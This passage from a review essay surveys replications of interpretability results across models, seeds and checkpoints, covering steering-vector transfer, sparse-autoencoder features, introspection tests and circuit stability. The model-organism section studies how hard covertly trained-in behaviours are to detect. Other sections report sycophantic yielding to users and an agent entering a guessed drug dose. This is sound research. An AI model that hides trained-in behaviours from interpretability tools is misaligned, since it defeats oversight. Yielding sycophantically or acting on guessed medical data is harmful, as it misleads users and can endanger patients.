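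Taken together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, even though the individual vectors differed. For example, one dictionary might represent a three-dimensional region with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions that cover the whole region. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the features would count as having reappeared.

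### Feature dictionaries from different training runs

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann tested whether a dictionary from one training run works in another. The experiments used a toy two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights, trained to track nested brackets, and nine seeds of Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream.

McCann found that the dictionary from seed 1 reconstructed the activity of the other seeds poorly in most layers unless a Procrustes rotation was applied, even though the dictionaries' features matched closely. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in the other seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Without the rotation, explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in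 most layers. With a rotation fitted on a single batch of text, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The toy network gave a similar result.

McCann concludes that separately trained networks compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The fitted rotations do look random, since they were as far from the identity as random rotations would be and no closer to a reordering of the coordinates than chance would predict.

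It is less clear whether the rotated networks have the same features. McCann also gave the toy network's autoencoders pure noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activity, and they rebuilt it with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score therefore requires little more than roughly matching those averages and correlations. A stricter test is whether the same features become active on the same tokens. For the Pythia seeds, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two networks from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it recovers a real but partial correspondence.

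The near-identical decoders are also hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should have rotated the decoder vectors too. In 512 dimensions, a random vector's best match among 4,096 others (the size of these dictionaries) typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. A shared seed might explain the similarity. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed, and they think this probably explains an earlier finding that features matched well between layers. If McCann's autoencoders also started from the same vectors and didn't move far during training, their decoders would look alike whichever network they were trained on. McCann's paper doesn't give the autoencoders' seeds, so this is only a possibility.

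### Do reused vectors push the wrong way?

McCann also loaded steering vectors from one seed into others without rotating them. In the toy experiment, the other four networks were trained with their input and output weights frozen at the first network's values. A vector that shifted the network's count of open brackets worked almost equally well in all of them, which McCann attributes to the shared output weights. Another vector needed about four times the dose in the other networks to have the same effect as in its own. A third had a larger effect in the other networks than in its own, a pattern McCann calls "inverted". At the lowest dose, it reduced accuracy in the other networks by 18 percentage points but had no effect in its own.

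The Pythia seeds share no weights. McCann extracted vectors for sentiment, a choice between names, and the size of numbers, using 20 sentences for each side of the contrast. In the other seeds, all three vectors fell into the "inverted" category at every dose, and their effects were 1.8 to 10 times as large as in the original network.

However, the experiment measured the effect as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how much the next-token probabilities changed and can't be negative. A vector that made a text's sentiment more positive and one that made it more negative could have the same score. The experiment therefore shows that the reused vectors disrupted the other networks more than the ones they came from, but not that they pushed the behaviour the wrong way.

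A random rotation wouldn't consistently reverse steering vectors. In d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and its randomly rotated version averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 512 that is 0.044, so about 95% of reused vectors would have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09 with the right direction. The −0.5 in the two-dimensional example would be 11 standard deviations from the average. About half of all reused vectors would point very slightly toward the right direction and half very slightly away from it, but nearly all of their effect would be along unrelated directions.

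It is still unclear why the reused vectors had larger effects than the originals. Residual stream activations may be smaller in some seeds, so that the same vector disturbs them more, but McCann doesn't test this. McCann recommends rotating a vector before reusing it but reports no steering results for rotated vectors, so the evidence for this advice has to come from other work. Chang and colleagues cite one example, in which Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a rotation to transfer refusal to models with other architectures.

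### Steering with a rotated vector

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this on models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Pythia. For each common word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's vectors to another's, then used it to translate the vectors for 300 other words.

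A good translation should reproduce a vector's side effects as well as its main effect. If pushing a model towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, the translated vector should do the same. Murphy and Brostow compared how the translated vector and the second model's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. The average rank correlation over 56 pairings of models from different families was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map they could fit reached 0.85 and 0.78, respectively. Rotations fitted to shuffled word pairs gave zero or slightly negative correlations.

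The rotation thus recovered about 92% of the linear map's effect, which can be much less than 92% of the effect of the model's own vector. When Murphy and Brostow moved vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text, the rotation achieved 84–85% of the linear map's effect but only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Transfer to a model trained on both images and text worked far better. They translated the difference between two words, such as "elephant" minus "dog", and added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs. The model then named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when steered with its own vector and almost none without steering.

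Their vectors all stand for single words, which makes it easy to collect thousands of matched pairs. A trait such as honesty has no such list, and it may not follow the same rotation. Sweeney found a much worse fit when trying to predict all the activity of one model from another. The models were Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. On text not used for fitting, the share of variance predicted (R²) was:

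| Map between the two models | R² |
|---|---|
| None (same coordinates) | −0.97 |
| Reordering with sign flips | −0.72 |
| Rotation | 0.15 |
| General linear map | 0.47 |

A rotation predicts only 15% of the variance here. This is consistent with McCann's reconstruction scores of 0.85 and above, because those don't require the two networks' activity to agree token by token. It is also consistent with Murphy and Brostow's findings, since the directions for common words could line up well while much of the remaining activity does not. But good results with word vectors are not enough to assume that any other vector will work after the same translation.

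### Vectors swapped between relatives

Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its coordinates. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with those of the version trained further on mathematical text, 96.2% matched their original position. For the version trained to follow instructions, all of them did.

Translating the vector therefore helps little between such models. Sweeney moved a sentiment vector from the base model to the mathematics version and measured how much it shifted the model's preference between positive and negative words. The effect was 1.18 for the unchanged vector, 1.14 after a fitted reordering with sign flips, and 1.34 after a rotation. When the vector was moved from the mathematics version to the base model, the unchanged vector did best, at 0.94, compared with 0.85 after the reordering and 0.79 after the rotation. Sweeney gives no result for a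 vector extracted in the receiving model, so these numbers don't show how much of the effect was lost in the move.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, do make that comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector for every layer of a model, with the rest of the weights frozen, so that the model solved more mathematics problems. They then swapped the vectors between relatives. In the table, 0 means that the receiving model did no better than without vectors, and 1 means that it gained as much as from its own:

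| Pair of relatives | First model's vectors in the second | Second model's vectors in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: base and instruct | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: base and mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: instruct and mathematics | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: base and instruct | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: base and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: instruct and mathematics | 0.05 | −0.34 |
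| Llama-3.1-8B: base and instruct | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped, but the average gain was only 0.37 of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. In all three groups, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruct version than the other way round. The 7B mathematics vectors gave the base model 0.74 of the gain from its own vectors, but made the instruct model worse. Some of these ratios may be unreliable, because when the gain from the receiving model's own vectors is small, a small change in accuracy changes the ratio a lot.

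Vectors swapped between the 1.5B base and mathematics models kept only about a third of their benefit, even though Sweeney found 96.2% of coordinates still in place between the same two models. Different coordinates therefore can't explain most of the loss. More likely, further training changed what the network does with a given direction, or reinforcement learning had tailored each set of vectors to details of its own model.

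A steering vector can also transfer because it triggers a useful opening word, even if the two models reason differently. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Such a vector should transfer to any related model that still encodes "To" in the same direction and still benefits from that opening.

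## What happened when published results were repeated on other models?

When researchers repeat a published experiment on another model, they usually rerun the whole procedure, extracting a new vector or finding new features instead of reusing the old ones. Some results have reproduced this way. Others did so only in some models, or only after a lot of tuning, and the reason is often unclear.

### A short history of replication

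Reinforcement learning researchers found early that results can vary widely between random seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. Different teams' code for the same algorithm also gave very different scores.

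Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) studied other kinds of machine learning in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They varied the starting weights, the data order, the tuning and the split between training and test data. The split generally affected scores the most, so a comparison that varies only the starting weights can miss much of the uncertainty. They recommended randomising as many of these choices as possible.

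In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began using a checklist to ask authors how many runs they did and how much the results varied. It also introduced a policy encouraging them to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* describes these changes and reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters within a year.

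Shared code makes it easier to repeat an experiment on the original model, but authors still often test a method on very few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "generalization blind spot" in steering research.

### What a failed replication can mean

If a result fails to repeat on another model, the original may have been false, perhaps because of a bug, a lucky run or a favourable choice of examples. It may also have been correct for the first model, while the second works differently. Or both models may have the same mechanism, and the experimenter may have used a layer, strength or prompt that suits only the first. For instance, training on insecure code failed to misalign some open models, and either the models or the learning rates chosen for them could have been responsible.

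When a result fails to repeat on a new model, rerunning the experiment on the original model can expose an error, and searching over settings on the new model can reveal poor tuning. If the effect is still missing after both checks, the models are more likely to really differ, though the difference may come only from the random seed. Two teams can also seem to disagree because they define success differently.

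### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues retested three methods on models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. One method, DoLa, is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict at that point. DoLa then favours tokens whose probability has grown most between that layer and the last one.

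Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. An earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.4 and 0.3. DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability grew by a factor of 6, while that of "Sydney" grew by a factor of 1.3.

The original DoLa experiments used only Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models and tuned it for each. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Of the other models, five stayed the same and three fell by up to 5 points. On a second test, about news, Llama 1 improved again but Pythia got worse.

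DoLa still helped the model that its inventors had used, but part of the published gain came from a scoring error. The original team had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On a version of TruthfulQA with several correct answers per question, DoLa therefore appeared to raise the score from 0.41 to 0.64. With correct scoring, the score rose to 0.52, about half as much.

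DoLa assumes that facts emerge gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tended to become probable at the same layer, so comparison with earlier layers gave little information. They suspected that the cause was the second stage of pretraining, which many newer models go through, but OLMo already showed the pattern after 100 billion tokens, very early in its first stage. This counts against their explanation for OLMo, though other models may differ.

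The other two methods use a vector to replace the examples in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model usually continues with "slow". To build a function vector, researchers average each attention head's output over many such prompts, then add up the averages of the most influential heads. Adding the result to the residual stream should make the model produce antonyms without any examples. To use a task vector, researchers copy the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them.

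Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each result with the accuracy the same model reached when it saw five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded a given share of that accuracy at their best layer:

| Method | Half | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
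| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning more than doubled the number of function vectors that recovered 90% of the accuracy, so many of the failures at default settings were due to the settings. In Mistral 7B, for example, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The original work found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J.

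The tuned results are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of many noisy scores, and so partly luck. For a model with 32 layers, the search covered 2,048 settings of layer, strength and number of heads. Each score came from only 50 test words, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at 50% accuracy. Even with this advantage, the best setting recovered no more than half of the accuracy in 24% of combinations, which makes those failures more convincing.

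Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, vocabularies, attention types and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained which models failed. All seven models with at least 13 billion weights responded fairly well to task vectors. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. The experiment didn't include models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so it can't show how much of the variation between models would also appear between seeds.

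### Coffee, tennis and coffins

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that researchers can steer the model with them. For example, when the team raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activity, Claude's advice on how to get to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

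Outsiders can't repeat this on Claude because they have no access to its internal activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of autoencoders with about 33,000 features per layer, whereas Anthropic's largest autoencoder had 34 million. A language model labeled each feature based on the texts that activated it.

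Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic result on Llama. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also worked as their labels suggested.

Other features were less predictable. A tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. One coffee feature produced coffee at a strength of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Two other features, in different layers, had the same label, but all three behaved differently.

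The coffin example suggests that some labels describe a concept when the feature tracks a string of letters. The examples with sports and drinks are weaker evidence because Ronge and colleagues showed only one continuation at each strength, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed seed. If steering at a strength of 1 had made tennis more likely but not certain, a single sample could easily have mentioned soccer. Repeating each prompt a hundred times would have shown whether the probability of tennis rose steadily with the strength.

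The comparison with Claude is also uncertain. The models differ, the autoencoders differ greatly in size, and even two autoencoders trained on the same model find partly different features. Anthropic expressed intervention strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activity, while Ronge and colleagues multiplied the feature's vector by a coefficient. Features with different normal levels of activity would need different coefficients, which may explain part of the fragility Ronge and colleagues saw.

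Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and they acknowledge that these aren't representative. Anthropic's best-known demonstrations were also selected. To compare the two models, researchers would need to draw features at random from both and count how many steer the output as their labels predict.

### Can other models detect an injected thought?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to Claude's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model remained coherent, reported the injection, and named the concept before its own text could give the concept away. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

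An independent attempt to repeat this on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low injection strengths, the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept. At high strengths, it repeated the concept in gibberish. One proposed explanation is that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the same Llama model could sometimes detect injections. They tested 821 concepts and eight layers. Depending on the layer, the model reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. It never reported an injection in 50 trials without one.

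The choice of layers may explain much of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 of 126. Their detection rate was lowest at layer 70, and their rate of correct naming was lowest at layer 80. The failed attempt used layer 84 for its main test and layers 70, 90 and 100 for further checks. If the true success rate at that depth were 0.7%, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time. The actual trials weren't independent, because they covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and some concepts are much harder to detect than others.

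Lederman and Mahowald also used a looser test of success than the failed attempt did. Their grader accepted related words and didn't require an immediate answer. The failed attempt ran the model with its weights rounded to eight bits, which might have disturbed the effect. Its failure therefore shows that the strict result didn't appear at the few settings tested, but gives little reason to think that Llama can't detect injections at all.

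Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. When Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the injection stopped before the model began its answer, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the injected concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a middle or late layer.

Some of the apparent detection came from a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, a model with an injected concept was as likely to say that another model had received an injection, which it had no evidence for, as to say that it had received one itself. At layer 30 and a high injection strength, Qwen also claimed to feel hands in 29% of answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported its own injection more often than it made any of these other claims,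 so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer.

Post-training seems to matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose authors include Lindsey, found the effect in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, a clear difference in report rates between trials with and without an injection first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't produce this difference.

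A model can also have an ability that its answers don't show. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activity, its detection rate for injections at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3%. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may therefore fail the original test even if it can detect injections.

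A prompt that improves one model's performance may worsen another's. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that including a document about introspection in the prompt improved detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Reusing the original prompt keeps the procedure constant but may put the new model at a disadvantage.

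Even a successful replication doesn't show that models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own internal states or only react to an irregularity and report it. Repeating the same test can't answer this, because both explanations predict that the model will report an injection.

### A known circuit, found by a newer method

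In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that make years after the start year more likely and earlier years less likely. Researchers at the company Goodfire later searched for the same mechanism in the same model using a different method, a cross-layer transcoder, and described the search in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

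A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a network's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing their activity. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature to predict the outputs of several layers. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and used the sentence about 1711 to find the features that most influenced the answer. It then measured how these features affected the model's output for every possible year.

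The search recovered much of the earlier result. Several influential features promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones, and some responded to large numbers in prices and percentages as well as dates. The search also required less manual experimentation than the original study.

The new features only partly matched the original neurons. The original neurons responded to the first year in the sentence, but some of the strongest new features promoted much the same years regardless. One feature affected the answer only when the first year was 1711. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and a third favoured even numbers after odd ones.

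Both teams studied the same trained network, so a different seed or training recipe can't explain these differences. Goodfire chose its features using one sentence, while the original study combined results from many, so some features may be peculiar to that sentence. The transcoder also only approximates the network and may divide its computation differently. The repeat supports the original finding about GPT-2 small and shows that the newer method can find a known mechanism, but it doesn't test whether other models have that mechanism.

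### *The Model Organism Lottery*

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular behaviour. A tool that finds the behaviour in one model organism may fail on another that acquired the same behaviour differently. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters using 61 models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

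They trained in three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each, they used three methods after normal post-training had finished:

- transcripts, which show the model conversations with the behaviour;
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that mention it indirectly;
- DPO on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer shows the behaviour.

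Each method had one version with only this material and another that added an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six variants. For the seventh, the researchers repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with the behaviour present in less than 2.5% of its data. They call this "integrated" training and consider it closer to how a real model might learn an unwanted behaviour.

**Matching the behaviour.** A stronger behaviour might be easier to find simply because it appears more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the variants showed each behaviour at similar rates. They measured the rates on 435 relevant prompts. The results for OLMo were:

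| Behaviour | Before training | After training, across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The submarine figures leave out the models trained on synthetic documents. The researchers excluded those models from the main comparison because their ordinary text showed signs of their training.

Because the models were matched on behaviour, they could not also be matched on amount of training. In OLMo, separate DPO taught the submarine habit with 368 examples, while the integrated version trained on 385,283 examples, about 7,000 of which concerned the habit. The comparison therefore tests complete training recipes and can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of training.

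The researchers used four interpretability methods to find the behaviour. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The other three start from the average difference in activity between the model organism and an earlier version of it. In steering, this difference is added to the model's activity, and another language model guesses the behaviour from the resulting text. The logit lens turns the difference into a list of likely words, and a judge checks how many relate to the behaviour. The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

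The behaviour was much easier to find in some variants than in others. The integrated models were usually among the hardest for the oracle and steering, although the logit lens did better on the integrated Italian-food model. The other training methods had no consistent ranking across behaviours and tools.

Behaviours were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model. Szablewski and colleagues used the model organisms as teachers and trained 96 students on their answers or on those of models that were merely instructed to show the behaviour. Teachers and students had different base models, to avoid subliminal learning. The activation oracle's average accuracy was:

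| Model tested | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, so its frequency can't explain the gap. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the original training data may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find. Students learn from ordinary-looking answers, so they may not pick up those traces. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

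Minder and colleagues reported that adding even a little unrelated data makes a trained-in behaviour harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues added much more, but did not consistently reproduce this result with the activation oracle. In eight comparisons, its accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. The logit lens results gave some support to the earlier finding. The new experiments used different models and behaviours, and also adjusted training to keep the behaviour equally common. About 36% of one source of unrelated data was duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than the researchers had intended.

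The source of the main training data also mattered. When the researchers replaced the submarine data with newly generated examples, the behaviour became harder to find with the logit lens and steering, though the models showed it about as often. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking of training methods unchanged in some tests for Italian food, but changed it substantially for baking.

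Some of these differences could have come from chance in training. To check, Szablewski and colleagues trained each of the seven OLMo baking variants with three different data orders. In nearly every case, the three models were about equally easy to interpret, and the exceptions still differed much less than models trained by different methods.

Pooling all seven sets gives a more useful estimate of the noise than three runs of one variant. But the baking behaviour was generally hard to find, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The same shuffling might produce larger differences in the submarine models, where some scores were much higher. The three runs differed only in data order during the added training, so they don't show what would happen with a base model from another pretraining run.

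## Does an effect last as training continues?

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it. An ablation result or a steering vector from one checkpoint may not carry over to earlier or later ones. Changes that developers have already made, such as safety training, may also wear off. To test whether a result carries over, researchers repeat the same test on many checkpoints of a run. To test whether a change lasts, they make the change, train the model further, and measure how much of the change is left.

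Heads and coordinates keep the same numbering across checkpoints from one run, so head 6 of layer 4 is the same head throughout, although its function may change.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used four simple tasks, including the name task that He and colleagues also studied, in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the model has to supply the other.

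In Pythia-160M, some attention heads changed function while performance stayed steady. Head 6 of layer 4 began copying the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head made the next item in a sequence more likely, but it lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model still solved the name task in the same way by dividing the solution into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and a last group promotes the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads that performed each step and measured how much of the step's effect those heads accounted for. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not shift dramatically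 during training. The larger models gave similar results, although Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used.

This is good evidence that the three steps lasted, but the test covered only those steps. With a share of 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and they could have changed unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues also found that the full list of components in a circuit could change considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models. Some of that change may be noise, since Méloux and colleagues found that the same search method is unstable even on a single model.

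*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed one task through the training of ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one run of Pythia-1B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They learned this within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. But none of the 11 models had the same three most important attention heads at both points. A single replacement is enough to change the top three, but the change in Pythia-1B was larger. Two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information at first, and by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

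The neurons that processed the subject of the sentence were more stable. In most runs, the number of neurons needed for half of the effect fell during the first half of training, and those still needed had usually belonged to the earlier, larger set. The main exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M, whose loss spiked during training. In both, the number of neurons needed rose sharply at the spike, so a circuit found before a loss spike needs checking again afterwards.

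Induction heads also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked them in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only about a billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. The first heads to show the induction pattern had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the heads that showed it at the end. In OLMo, this was entirely because more heads joined later. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also lost the pattern. Xu removed several of these heads to see whether they still mattered:

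| Heads removed | What they had become by the end | Change in accuracy when the pattern first appeared | Change in accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early induction heads in Pythia | Attention sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| One early induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | – | −0.3 points |
| Another early induction head in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 points |

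An attention sink gives most of its attention to the first token, whatever the text. A duplicate-token head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step in induction. The last head in the table had therefore lost the induction pattern but still contributed to the task, and anyone looking only at attention patterns would have wrongly dismissed it. The effects are small, and Xu studied one run of each model. However, removing this head did clearly more damage than removing random heads from the same layers.

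### Directions and behaviours

Steering vectors can keep working for longer during training than the heads in a circuit keep their roles. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first working vectors came from 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the fully post-trained model, though vectors from later checkpoints had larger effects.

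The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. That is far higher than for unrelated directions, but most of each early vector is still orthogonal to its later counterpart, so anyone who reuses an old vector should check for side effects even if it still changes the trait.

A behaviour can be equally common at two checkpoints but occur in response to different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. They presented a moral question with a verdict filled in as the model's own answer, then had the user disagree. Most models already tended to yield to the user before post-training. At the end of OLMo-3-7B's first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of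 the next stage, which introduced instruction-style text, the difference was 0.59.

The questions on which a model yielded most became fixed much later in training. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly each finished model would yield on each of 240 questions. They first used an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its answers under pressure and measured how much of the remaining error this removed. In the three training histories they describe in most detail, adding the answers under pressure from pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15%. For Tülu-3 8B, adding those from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85%, while adding those from a sibling model, trained from the same base by another route, removed 19%. The questions on which a base model or a sibling yields most are therefore a poor guide to those on which the finished model will.

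### Selective neurons and the case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that researchers should explain why training produces a behaviour as well as how the finished network carries it out. Like Sellam and colleagues, they care more about the training procedure than about any one trained model. They want researchers to be able to predict a property before training ends, then correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property. If the neurons involved in a task keep changing, a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the network at the wrong level.

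Biderman and colleagues give the example of selective neurons, which respond mainly to a single class, such as one kind of object. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers, but later work found that they harmed performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive et al., 2023) tracked selectivity in the image classifier ResNet-50. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. In the earlier layers, it then fell quickly over the next three to five passes before levelling off. According to Biderman and colleagues, the selective neurons in a finished network are a remnant of early training, so researchers who tried to explain the network through them were studying a side effect.

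The example shows that a component can be easy to interpret without being useful to the finished model. Researchers can sometimes discover this without the training history. Xu removed Pythia's former induction heads from the final checkpoint and found that they no longer contributed. The earlier checkpoints showed why those heads had once mattered. Biderman and colleagues also accept that developers often need short-term fixes before anyone has a theory of how a problem arises.

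### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, for safety and then for helpfulness. The models worked as agents with simulated tools. Many requests were legitimate but risky. For example, a user asked for a patient's dose of a drug to be increased but didn't give the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

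Both stages used DPO, and other language models scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with the ratio

persistence = [safety(S, H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)],

where S means safety training alone, H helpfulness training alone, and S, H safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose the safety scores are 1.0 after H, 2.5 after S and 2.2 after both. The persistence is then (2.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training left the safety gain intact, and 0 means that it removed the whole gain.

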